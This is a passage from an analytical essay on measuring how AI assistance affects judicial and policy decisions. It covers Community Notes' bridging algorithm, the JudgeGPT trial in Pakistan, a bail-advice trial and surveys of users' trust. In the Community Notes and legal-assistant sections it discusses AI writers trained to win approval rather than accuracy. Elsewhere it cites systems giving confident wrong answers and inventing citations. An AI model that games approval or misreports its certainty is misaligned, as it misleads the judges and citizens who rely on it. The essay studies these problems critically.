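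The score rewards sincere answers, which can be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same idea to look for correct answers. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Even those who know it isn't expect most others to say yes, so "no" is more common than people predict. The method works because some people know something the others don't. In a dispute over how much weight an expense deserves, a surprisingly common answer may show only that judges were wrong about their colleagues' values.

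With AI assistance, a positive score may show that judges have underestimated how many colleagues use the same assistant. If 90 percent of judges follow its advice to order five years, but they predict on average that only 60 percent will choose five, that answer scores ln(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.41. The score is meant to reward private knowledge, but here it rewards the AI's recommendation. If the judges know that everyone has the assistant and predict 90 percent, the score is zero.

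Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasts on questions that will never resolve, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate if the government never raises it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another group of skilled forecasters. If the two groups cannot communicate, the truth is the most obvious target for both. In an experiment on questions that did resolve, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded according to the outcome. The researchers also used the method to forecast how policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, where nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

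Forecasters in both groups can match a popular chatbot's answer instead of reporting their own judgment. Suppose a policy analyst's own evidence suggests a 50 percent chance of large job losses, but the chatbot says 30 percent and she expects the other group to copy it. She will earn more by saying 30. The experiment's result therefore may not hold for forecasters who all have access to the same AI system, and someone would need to repeat it with them.

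### Approval from people who usually disagree

Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, works on this principle. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

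The programme infers those viewpoints from past ratings. It codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and then fits this equation, known as matrix factorisation, to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

The first term, μ, is a constant, and i(rater) measures how generous a rater is. The two f terms place raters and notes on a line, with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's term, i(note), is the helpfulness that remains after the equation accounts for viewpoint. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which describes a dataset built from the programme, X publishes a note only if this score exceeds 0.40.

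Suppose 90 raters belong to camp A, with f = 1, and ten belong to camp B, with f = −1. Let μ be 0.4 and let every rater be equally generous:

| | Camp A finds it helpful | Camp B finds it helpful | All raters | i(note) | f(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Note with broad appeal | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.45 | 0 |

A majority vote would rank the partisan note first. The equation attributes most of that note's support to viewpoint, so the note scores too low to be published. The real system also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero and applies several further checks. X publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can test the system. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that a reconstruction gave 99.7 percent of notes the same status as X did.

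A single dimension may not be enough to describe how raters disagree. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) added a second dimension to the basic model and refitted it to 212.9 million ratings. The first dimension separated left from right. The second was largely independent of the first and improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most.

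Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have published them. But their result matters for scoring legal or policy work in the same way. Two judges may share a party but disagree about how closely to follow the text of a statute. If the scoring system records only their party, it won't count their agreement about a piece of work as agreement between opponents.

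### AI-written and AI-assisted notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while human raters alone decided which ones to publish. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran one of these AI writers for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. The 42,521 volunteers who rated the notes could see which ones were AI-written.

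On a scale from 0 to 100, raters near the political centre scored the AI's notes about ten points higher than the human ones. The advantage was about as large among raters on the left but only about one point among those on the right. X published 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of the human ones, but the AI could write about a post only after users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71 percent of comparisons were ties. The AI's note was rated higher in 54 percent of the rest.

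The comparison was between AI and people, so it provides little evidence about whether AI helps people write better notes. Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, is closer to AI assistance, although the roles are reversed. An AI system drafts a note, volunteers suggest changes, and the AI revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of such notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and found that the final versions scored higher than the first drafts.

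Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, as with the law students who revised their memos, because X replaces a draft more readily when raters have scored it badly. In the data on revisions, drafts improved by 0.067 less for each extra 0.1 in their initial score, as we would expect if luck played a large part in the scores. Asking new volunteers to rate some unrevised drafts a second time would show how large a part it played.

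Only 1.8 percent of the collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes by people alone. But the typical collaborative note had five raters, while the typical human note had 23, and ratings started over with each new version. The posts also differed, since 76.5 percent of those with a collaborative note had no other kind of note. De and colleagues' scores therefore cannot show whether a person and an AI together write better notes than either would alone.

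The AI also took advice selectively, using 38 percent of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1 percent of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment. This is sensible for a fact-checking note, but an assistant that drafted policy advice the same way would leave out much of what the experts disagreed about.

### Quality or inoffensiveness

Cross-camp approval could be good evidence of quality. If people on the left tend to accept weak arguments for left-wing conclusions, and people on the right do the same for right-wing ones, a note that satisfies both has passed two different tests. Published notes seem to be accurate in at least one area. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of them entirely accurate.

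But accurate notes often fail to win approval. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in different languages, cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report which found that 74% of notes correctly debunking election misinformation did not attract enough agreement to be published. A lack of approval from both camps is therefore a poor sign that a note is wrong, particularly on divisive subjects, even though approval may be a reasonable sign that it is sound.

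The reasons that raters gave in Li and Bakker's study help to explain what they were rewarding. Raters could attach labels to their ratings, and the entries are average percentages for posts that had both kinds of note:

| Label | Which raters could choose it | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | Those who found the note at least somewhat helpful | 58 | 51 |
| Argumentative or biased | Those with criticisms | 15 | 22 |
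| Incorrect | Those with criticisms | 24 | 23 |
| Note not needed | Those with criticisms | 37 | 26 |

The AI's notes did better on sources and tone, but critics were about equally likely to call them incorrect. Better sources are an improvement, and raters may miss some errors, but the pattern resembles the trials with law students, where AI improved organisation and clarity more reliably than accuracy. An assistant can gain approval on both sides by removing a provocative adjective without changing the facts.

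Approval becomes weaker evidence when developers train an AI system to obtain it. The staff who run Community Notes built an AI writer that learned from what raters had found helpful. Other models predict whether each draft will win approval and discard those that probably won't, and the system can delete a note after as few as three ratings. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X published. Its high approval rate could come from good research or from predicting what raters like, so researchers would have to check the facts in a random sample of its notes to find out.

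The same training could make a legal assistant too agreeable. In the email dispute, plaintiffs' lawyers might favour five years and defendants' lawyers one. An assistant that learned from both groups' ratings could start recommending three years in every such case, because neither side objects strongly to it. Both groups might then rate the assisted orders more highly, even when the evidence the plaintiff needed was in the fourth year.

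## Field trials and official records

Official records show what happened after a judgment, such as whether the losing party appealed or a released defendant returned to court. In a field trial, researchers randomise AI assistance during real work and compare the recorded outcomes with and without it. The rulings bind real people, so researchers don't need to ask whether an exercise resembles the job. But courts keep these records to manage their caseload, and the records measure the quality of rulings only indirectly.

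### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe what they call the first large-scale field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, for Pakistan's trial courts. When a judge asks a question, the system searches about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

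About half of the country's trial judges volunteered, 1,559 in all. The researchers assigned them at random to three arms:

| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using JudgeGPT in court work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The targeted course greatly increased use of the tool. Judges who took it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had the tool but took only the general course. Even in the control group, 55 percent said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week.

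In the median district, one judge in five had JudgeGPT with targeted training. In their main result, which concerns speed, Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, 6.3 percent above the average of about 29,200.

That figure comes from comparing districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT in the first wave, in March 2024. The researchers did not compare the three arms because the court records end in December 2024, before the control group's course began in February 2025. Volunteers were randomly assigned to arms, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. Judges in districts with many volunteers may also have been trying harder to clear their backlogs. The researchers found no significant differences between high- and low-exposure districts before the trial, which is reassuring but weaker than random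 assignment.

The estimate is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges account for a 6.3 percent rise, each of them must have resolved about 32 percent more cases. But judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, while the average participant decided about 28 cases a week. One prompt for every five or six cases seems unlikely to save that much time.

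Ordinary growth in the number of cases closed in large districts may explain part of JudgeGPT's apparent effect. Pakistan's trial courts closed 50 percent more cases in 2024 than in 2023. The main analysis adjusts for this growth as if it added the same number of closed cases in every district, although it presumably added more in large ones. If large districts also scored high on exposure, their growth would look like an effect of JudgeGPT. The exposure measure also looks odd, because it should be a share between 0 and 1 but the paper's summary table lists values up to 48.

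The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, but a version using the logarithm of the number of treated judges just missed the usual threshold for significance. That version implies that doubling the number of treated judges would add about 15,000 cases a year, half of the average district's total. JudgeGPT may well have helped judges work faster, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

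### Appeals

Mehmood and colleagues checked whether faster rulings were worse by counting appeals heard by another judge in the same district court system. The average was 19.4 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. In a district where one judge in five had JudgeGPT with targeted training, the estimated rate was 0.17 lower, with an interval from 0.36 lower to 0.02 higher. The researchers call the decline suggestive, but it is not statistically significant after their strictest correction for testing several outcomes.

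The appeal rate fell slightly, but the number of appeals probably rose. A district with 29,200 resolved cases and the average appeal rate has about 565 appeals. After the estimated changes, it would have about 31,050 resolved cases and 595 appeals. The additional cases therefore led to appeals nearly as often as the others, which is some evidence that judges were not rushing them.

A low appeal rate is limited evidence that the rulings were good. A losing party who thinks the judge was wrong may lack the money to appeal or prefer to settle. Another may appeal a sound ruling to postpone paying a debt until the appeal is over. People also appeal when they expect the next judge to disagree with the first, and that expectation depends on the reputation of the courts as well as on the ruling.

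AI can change these motives without changing the quality of the decision. Suppose an assistant helps judges write clear, confident reasons but leads them to make more mistakes. The clearer reasons persuade some people that an appeal against a wrong ruling would fail. In this invented example, losing parties appeal 5 percent of wrong rulings without AI and 3 percent with it, and 1.6 percent of right rulings in both cases:

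| Per 1,000 rulings | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 100 | 150 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Appeals against right rulings | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| All appeals | 19.4 | 18.1 |

Wrong rulings have risen by half, but the appeal rate has fallen. The rate can also fall because AI changes the mix of cases. If AI mainly helps judges clear uncontested cases, which nobody would appeal, appeals per 1,000 cases will fall even if every contested ruling stays the same.

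On a disputed question, an appeal rate may not reflect the effect of AI at all. If an assistant leads judges to order defendants to produce one year of emails instead of five, plaintiffs will start to appeal where defendants did before, and the total may not change. Researchers could detect the shift by recording which side appealed.

### Reversals and second decisions

Researchers learn more from a reversal than from an appeal, because a reversal means another judge has examined the ruling and rejected it. Mehmood and colleagues cannot use reversals yet because appeals to Pakistan's higher courts move slowly. The researchers expect to wait several years for meaningful figures, and by then the version of JudgeGPT they tested will be very old.

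Reversal rates can also mislead when they are calculated per appeal. Suppose litigants appeal 20 of 1,000 rulings and the higher court reverses five, a rate of 25 percent. If clearer reasons then persuade five litigants to give up hopeless appeals, the court hears 15 and still reverses five. The rate rises to 33 percent, which wrongly suggests that the judges have become worse. Counting reversals per 1,000 rulings avoids this mistake, since there are five in both periods.

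Even the better measure covers only rulings that someone appealed, and it depends on what appeal judges are willing to correct. They often let a discretionary order stand unless it is clearly unreasonable, so they might uphold either the one-year or the five-year order on the emails. A low reversal rate on such motions would show that judges had stayed within the permitted range, but not whether AI had improved their choices within it. If the appeal judges use the same AI system, they may also repeat the trial judge's mistake.

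Researchers could avoid the gaps in the appeal record by drawing a random sample of resolved cases, including those nobody appealed, and asking other judges to decide them again. The new judges would see the file but not the original ruling, and would not use AI. If they reached the original result in 70 percent of the cases first decided without AI and 75 percent of those decided with it, AI would have brought rulings closer to what an independent colleague would decide. Researchers would need about 1,250 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

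This is expensive, but a court system that buys an AI tool for more than a thousand judges could probably afford it. The results would need careful interpretation because the new judges cannot question the witnesses, so they may depart from a ruling that depended on who seemed truthful. On contested motions, a judge can also agree with colleagues and still be wrong. Having several judges decide each case again would help separate the cases where nearly everyone disagrees with the original ruling from those on which judges are divided.

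### The written opinions

Mehmood and colleagues also examined the judges' rulings. Pakistan does not systematically digitise the judgments of its lower courts, so participating judges submitted about 4,000 of their own through the courses. An LLM grader, GPT-5-mini, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, without labels showing which came first. It rated the later opinion better 42 percent of the time in the control group. The estimate for judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training was 17 points higher, at 59 percent.

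The difference could be due to chance. The interval runs from roughly zero to 34 points, and a joint test of both JudgeGPT arms gives a p-value of 0.19. The analysis covers 259 judges, but very few of them may have been controls. In a subsample of 286 judges described in a separate table, 265 had targeted training and only 16 were controls. If the opinions came from a similar mix of judges, a handful of controls could have produced much of the gap.

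The control group's rate of 42 percent is also puzzling. If a judge's writing doesn't change, the grader should prefer the later opinion about half the time, apart from ties. Ties may have counted against the later opinion, control judges may have chosen weaker opinions to submit the second time, or the figure may be off by chance. Judges who had just finished a course on writing with AI may also have chosen which opinions to submit differently, since they knew their teachers would see the work.

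Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked the model's grading by comparing 90 pairs of opinions, also blind. They agreed with each other on 73 percent of the pairs that neither called a tie, and with the model on 71 percent. Where both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model's choice matched theirs 76 percent of the time. By this test, the model could replace one of the lawyers nearly as well as the other lawyer could.

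The check does not rule out that the grader prefers AI-written text. According to detection software, AI wrote about 15 percent of the text in the control judges' opinions, and the share was 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training. JudgeGPT and the grader both run on OpenAI models. Researchers could test for this preference by having the lawyers judge more pairs from each arm.

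Simpler measures of the text also don't rule out harm. Opinions were about as long and as readable in all arms, but the number of references to statutes and precedents, which averages about seven per opinion in the control group, may have fallen. The estimates for both JudgeGPT arms are negative, and although neither is statistically significant by itself, a joint test gives p = 0.037. Mehmood and colleagues see no significant decline. Because several outcomes were tested, the joint result could easily be due to chance. Even a real decline would be an improvement if judges dropped only irrelevant citations, so someone would have to read the opinions to find out whether they left out precedents that mattered.

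In most of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure, or for help with text whose content they had already settled. In about a fifth, they handed over a substantial part of the decision. One judge described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" An answer to that prompt could change who wins without affecting an appeal rate or a score for clear writing. Researchers could also compare how often plaintiffs win, or how often judges grant bail, in each arm to see whether JudgeGPT moved outcomes in one direction.

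### What bail records leave out

Bail seems to offer a better record than appeals, because a released defendant either commits a new offence or does not. The trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between a signature bond and cash bail soon after an arrest. A signature bond releases the person without a deposit. Cash bail requires the person to pay a set sum first, and those who cannot pay stay in jail.

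The AI here was much simpler than a chatbot. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that scores the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

Suppose that a good decision means imposing cash bail on people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond, and on nobody else. There are four possibilities:

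| | Would not reoffend if released | Would reoffend if released |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | True negative | False negative |
| Cash bail | False positive | True positive |

Because of the selective labels problem, the records fill in only the top row. Even the records of people who pay their cash bail do not supply the missing entries, because these people have a deposit to lose and may behave differently than they would on a signature bond.

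Researchers cannot solve the problem by comparing only the people whom judges released. If an assistant made judges so cautious that they released only the ten safest people in every 100, the reoffending rate among released defendants would look excellent, but it would leave out the many others who were jailed for no good reason.

### How randomised advice fills part of the gap

The solution that Ben-Michael and colleagues use depends on a number that nobody knows but that randomisation holds steady. Let N be the number of people, out of every 100 arrested, who would not reoffend if released on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and is a true negative, or gets cash bail, and is a false positive. Therefore:

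false positives = N − true negatives

If chance decides in which cases the judge sees the advice, N is the same on average with and without it. When researchers subtract one group from the other, N drops out:

change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

The right-hand side contains only people whom the judge released, so the records are enough to calculate it. Suppose that judges without AI release 70 people out of 100 and 14 of them reoffend, while judges with AI release 74 and 16 reoffend:

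| Per 100 people arrested | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Released and reoffended (false negatives) | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| Released and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 56 | 58 | +2 |
| Given cash bail needlessly (false positives) | N − 56 | N − 58 | −2 |

False positives fall from four to two if N is 60, and from 24 to 22 if N is 80. Researchers cannot tell how often judges impose cash bail needlessly, but they know that judges do so two fewer times per 100 cases with AI.

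The method needs two conditions besides random assignment. First, the advice must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a man that a computer considers him dangerous, he may behave differently after release, and N would then differ between the two groups. Second, the advice in one case must not affect decisions in others. A judge who sees the formula's recommendation in half of the cases could learn to predict it in the rest, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. To reduce this risk, the researchers analysed only first arrests.

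### Which error is worse

With AI, the judges in the example make two more false negatives and two fewer false positives. The total number of errors has not changed. Whether their decisions are better depends on how bad each error is. Let a false negative cost 1 and a false positive cost w. Then:

change in total cost = 2 − 2w

If someone considers a needless cash bail as bad as a new offence, w is 1 and AI doesn't change the total cost. If they consider it twice as bad, w is 2 and AI lowers the total cost by 2. If they consider it a tenth as bad, w is 0.1 and AI raises the total cost by 1.8.

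As with the email motion, more data would not settle this part of the question. Two judges who agreed on every number in the table, including N, could still disagree about how much weight to give a crime victim's injury relative to a harmless defendant's lost job.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can test every value of the weight w, so they do not have to choose one. It can report the values for which the data show that decisions with AI are better, those for which they are worse, and those for which the data are inconclusive. Readers can then look up the result for the weight they favor. In the example, ignoring sampling error, decisions with AI are better if w is above 1 and worse if it is below 1.

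### What the bail trial found

In the actual trial, the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The overall error rate, with both errors weighted equally, was unchanged.

The judge did not take much of the advice. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it and 75.5 percent after seeing it. The share of people who received cash bail barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.6 percent. If every additional agreement had corrected an error and the advice had caused no new ones, errors would have fallen by only about six per 100 cases.

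The trial could easily have missed an improvement of that size. These results cover the first 12 of its 30 months, with about 945 cases in each group. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of roughly five to seven percentage points either way, depending on how many released people reoffend. The results are good evidence that the advice made no dramatic difference, but they are compatible with a modest benefit or harm.

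Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined what would happen if the formula made the decisions alone. The records show how people behaved when the judge released them despite a recommendation of cash bail. They don't show how people would have behaved if released when the formula recommended release but the judge imposed cash bail, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases without advice. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. On missed court dates and violent crime, the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reports that the formula produced more needless cash bail for non-white arrestees than for white ones, a disparity the researchers did not find in the judge's decisions. A large language model making the decisions in the judge's place also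 did worse than the judge.

The result for violent crime depends heavily on giving false negatives and false positives equal weight. The formula recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, while the judge imposed it on about 25 percent. Suppose that five people in every 100 would commit a violent crime. A rule that imposes cash bail on ten more people in every 100 than the judge does can remove at most five false negatives and must add at least five false positives, so it cannot reduce the total number of errors, however well it predicts. Most people would consider a violent crime worse than a needless demand for bail, and someone who gave it much more weight might prefer the harsher rule. The formula already includes a choice of this kind, because it accounts for how much misbehaviour the local authorities will tolerate.

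The scoring also leaves out whether cash bail would have prevented an offence. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have reoffended on a signature bond, even though some of these people would also have reoffended after paying bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options. Identifying the people whose offences bail would prevent requires stronger assumptions, since nobody receives both decisions.

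The method works for bail because a person's behaviour after release does not depend on whether the judge saw the advice. Researchers could use it for other decisions with the same structure, such as whether a safety assessor should block a system that might cause harm. It would not fill the similar gap in the appeal records, where nobody appealed. AI changes the ruling itself, so the number of rulings that a higher court would reverse differs between the two groups. The order on the emails has no equivalent of N, because no later event shows whether one year or five was right.

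## What experts and affected people report

Researchers can ask a judge whether AI helped with a ruling, and ask the plaintiff whether the ruling was fair. Such surveys are cheap, and researchers can use them for any question, even one that no later event will settle, such as whether the judge should have ordered the disclosure of one year of emails or five. But the answers are evidence of quality only if people rate good judgments higher than bad ones. Researchers can check this on tasks where they can also measure performance directly.

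### Estimated and actual scores

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans attempt 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. The participants were members of the public, not lawyers, and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved and how many they would have solved without ChatGPT. The researchers compared their scores with those of 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems unaided in an earlier study.

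| | Participants' estimate | Measured score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 | 3.52 |
| Without ChatGPT | 11.61 | 9.45 | 2.16 |
| Difference | 4.89 | 3.53 | 1.36 |

Participants thought they had solved about three and a half more problems than they had. Much of that error cancels out in the assistance effect (last row), because they also seem to have overestimated what they could do alone. They were right that ChatGPT helped, but they exaggerated the gain by roughly 40 percent. This figure is approximate because the second row compares one group's guesses with another group's scores.

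Some of the participants' overconfidence was probably in ChatGPT rather than in themselves. They thought it would have solved about 17 or 18 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most of them rarely prompted it more than once per question. Someone who copies answers from a system they believe is nearly always right will expect a high score. Similarly, a judge's rating of an AI-assisted ruling may mostly reflect the judge's opinion of the AI.

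Participants' self-ratings were too high, and they were also only a weak guide to who scored better. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.32. Participants' confidence in individual answers averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A court that asked judges to flag the AI-assisted rulings they felt least sure of would therefore catch some mistakes but miss many others.

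In a second experiment, with 452 people, the researchers included their own unaided group and offered a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. The people with AI still overestimated their scores (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*).

People don't always err in this direction. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test and, on average, did better than predicted. They underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI assistance, though the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Researchers therefore can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a standard amount.

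### Experts who misjudged their own speed

Speed should be easier to judge than quality, because people can time their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 experienced open-source software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

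The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they estimated that it had saved them 20 percent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, which are much stronger than those of early 2025. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant here because, unlike the people who solved admission-test problems, they were experts doing their normal work, and they were wrong about whether AI helped, not just about how much. But sixteen people are too few to show that experts usually make this mistake, and the law students in the Minnesota trial of GPT-4 correctly ranked their assignments by how much the model had helped.

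### Do law students know when AI is wrong?

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), John, Singh and Panachakel gave three AI systems 60 questions on Indian contract law. ChatGPT answered 53 correctly, Perplexity 46 and Meta AI 41. The systems also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong answers a rating of at least 9, so a student who relied on its high ratings would have had no warning of its mistakes. Perplexity gave ratings that high to nine of its 14 wrong answers, and ChatGPT to four of its seven. The prompt may have encouraged the high ratings, because it told each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

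One question, whether a 2018 change in the law applied to existing contracts, had no settled answer. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in 2024. The researchers wanted the systems to recognise that the law was uncertain, but Meta AI treated the matter as settled, with a confidence of 10. This is a useful way to include a disputed question in a known-answer test, because a grader can check whether the AI's answer acknowledges the dispute even if nobody can say which side is right.

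The paper's full title also asks whether students know when legal AI is wrong, but the researchers did not test that. The 380 Indian law students in the study never saw the AI systems' answers. They filled in a questionnaire about their habits. Students who had repeatedly come across made-up citations rated how often they checked AI's work at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one.

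John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences teach students to check, although they acknowledge that the survey can't establish this. It could equally be that students who check more find more errors. Suppose one in 20 of an AI system's citations is made up. A student who checks 100 citations will find about five fakes. A student who receives the same 100 but checks only ten has about a 60 percent chance of finding none, and would then honestly report never having seen a made-up citation.

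The researchers already have what they need for a better test. They could show students the three systems' 180 answers and count how many of the 40 wrong ones the students identify.

### When there is no score to compare

Researchers used an answer key to find that the people solving admission-test problems were overconfident, and timed the developers to find that they were slower than they thought. On the email motion, researchers would have only the judge's opinion. If she says that the AI improved her ruling, she may be right, or she may just trust the AI. The AI may also have persuaded her that its suggested order was good, so the same argument would have changed both her ruling and her opinion of it. She may not know how much the AI influenced her, like the analysts who repeated their agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

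Despite these problems, evaluations of AI in courts rely heavily on what users say. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, mapped 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system. Only seven had a publicly available evaluation. One more was in the middle of a randomised trial, and the other 37 had no public evaluation, although some organisations may have tested their tools privately. Of the 27 tools already in full use, 22 had no public evaluation.

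Sargeant found that the existing evaluations relied on self-reported time savings and users' satisfaction with the output. By that method, the AI tools in METR's trial would have been judged a success, with a time saving of 20 percent. None of the UK studies measured how AI affected the people whose cases it helped to process.

### How the public rates AI-assisted rulings

Litigants and the public can also say whether a process seems fair. The largest UK experiments that Sargeant describes are by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025). They asked members of the public to read a short description of a tribunal that hears appeals about matters such as welfare benefits. For some participants, the description included AI assistance. In one experiment, with 1,186 people, the description said that AI summarised the bundle, the file of documents the judge receives before the hearing. Only 21.7 percent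 agreed that this process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9 percent for the existing process.

In the second experiment, with 1,242 people, AI recorded and summarised the hearing. Agreement that the process was fair fell from 23.3 percent without AI to 14.5 percent with it. Ratings of the existing process differed much more between the two experiments, at 57.9 percent in the first and 23.3 percent in the second. Perhaps the descriptions differed, or the two figures count agreement differently. Either way, the percentages depend heavily on how researchers set up the question, so the fall within each experiment is more informative than the level.

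A survey of 2,246 people in Kenya by Flanagan and colleagues gave a different result. Participants rated a judge's decision as equally legitimate, within the margin of error, whether a human or an AI law clerk had supplied the legal analysis. Kenyans may have different expectations of their courts, but the studies also made different comparisons. The Kenyan judge had a clerk in both versions, whereas the British experiments compared AI assistance with the existing process. Some British participants may have objected to a judge relying on anyone's summary instead of reading the file. Adding a version to the British experiments in which a human clerk summarised the bundle would show how much of the fall was due to AI.

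People's opinion of the existing system also affects their answers. Ludwig and colleagues found that Germans became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after reading about unequal sentences, while judges, who already knew about the inequality, did not. Approval of a court's AI could therefore rise because of bad news about its judges, even if the AI had not changed.

Knowing who produced a piece of work can also affect how people judge it. In experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, British participants who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on an AI system's advice than on a lawyer's. When participants knew the source, there was no clear difference. The advice was the same whether or not they knew the source, so at least one set of answers must have reflected something other than its quality.

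### What an explanation does to trust

A court might hope to win back trust by explaining how it uses AI. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with AI assistance. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the experiment, gives the results on seven-point scales:

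| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations made a large difference, but participants ended up only slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4 on the seven-point scale for reliability, and still below it for emotional trust. The headline's claim that people "trust" such decisions is therefore somewhat overstated.

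The press release doesn't mention whether the rulings varied in quality. If people behave as they said they would, this is another reason not to take a falling appeal rate as a sign of better rulings.

### Two views of perceived fairness

On one view, fair treatment is part of what makes a decision good. Suppose two judges limit the search to one year of emails. The first reads the plaintiff's argument and explains why it failed, and the second signs an AI system's draft without reading it. The plaintiff loses the same four years of emails either way, but the second judge wrongs her in a way the first does not. In interviews that Sargeant summarises, judges in Germany argued that parties have a right to understand and challenge the reasons for a decision. In the Dublin experiment, explanations raised trust mainly by making participants feel respected, which suggests that people care about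 how they are treated.

On the other view, perceived fairness is a poor guide because a persuasive explanation can make even a bad decision seem fair. The second judge could attach a fluent, courteous explanation written by the AI, and the plaintiff would feel that someone had considered her argument when nobody had. An American study by Hagan (2024) shows how this could happen. Fifteen people tried an AI tool for legal help that invented case citations and referred them to the wrong jurisdiction, but their average trust in it still rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6.

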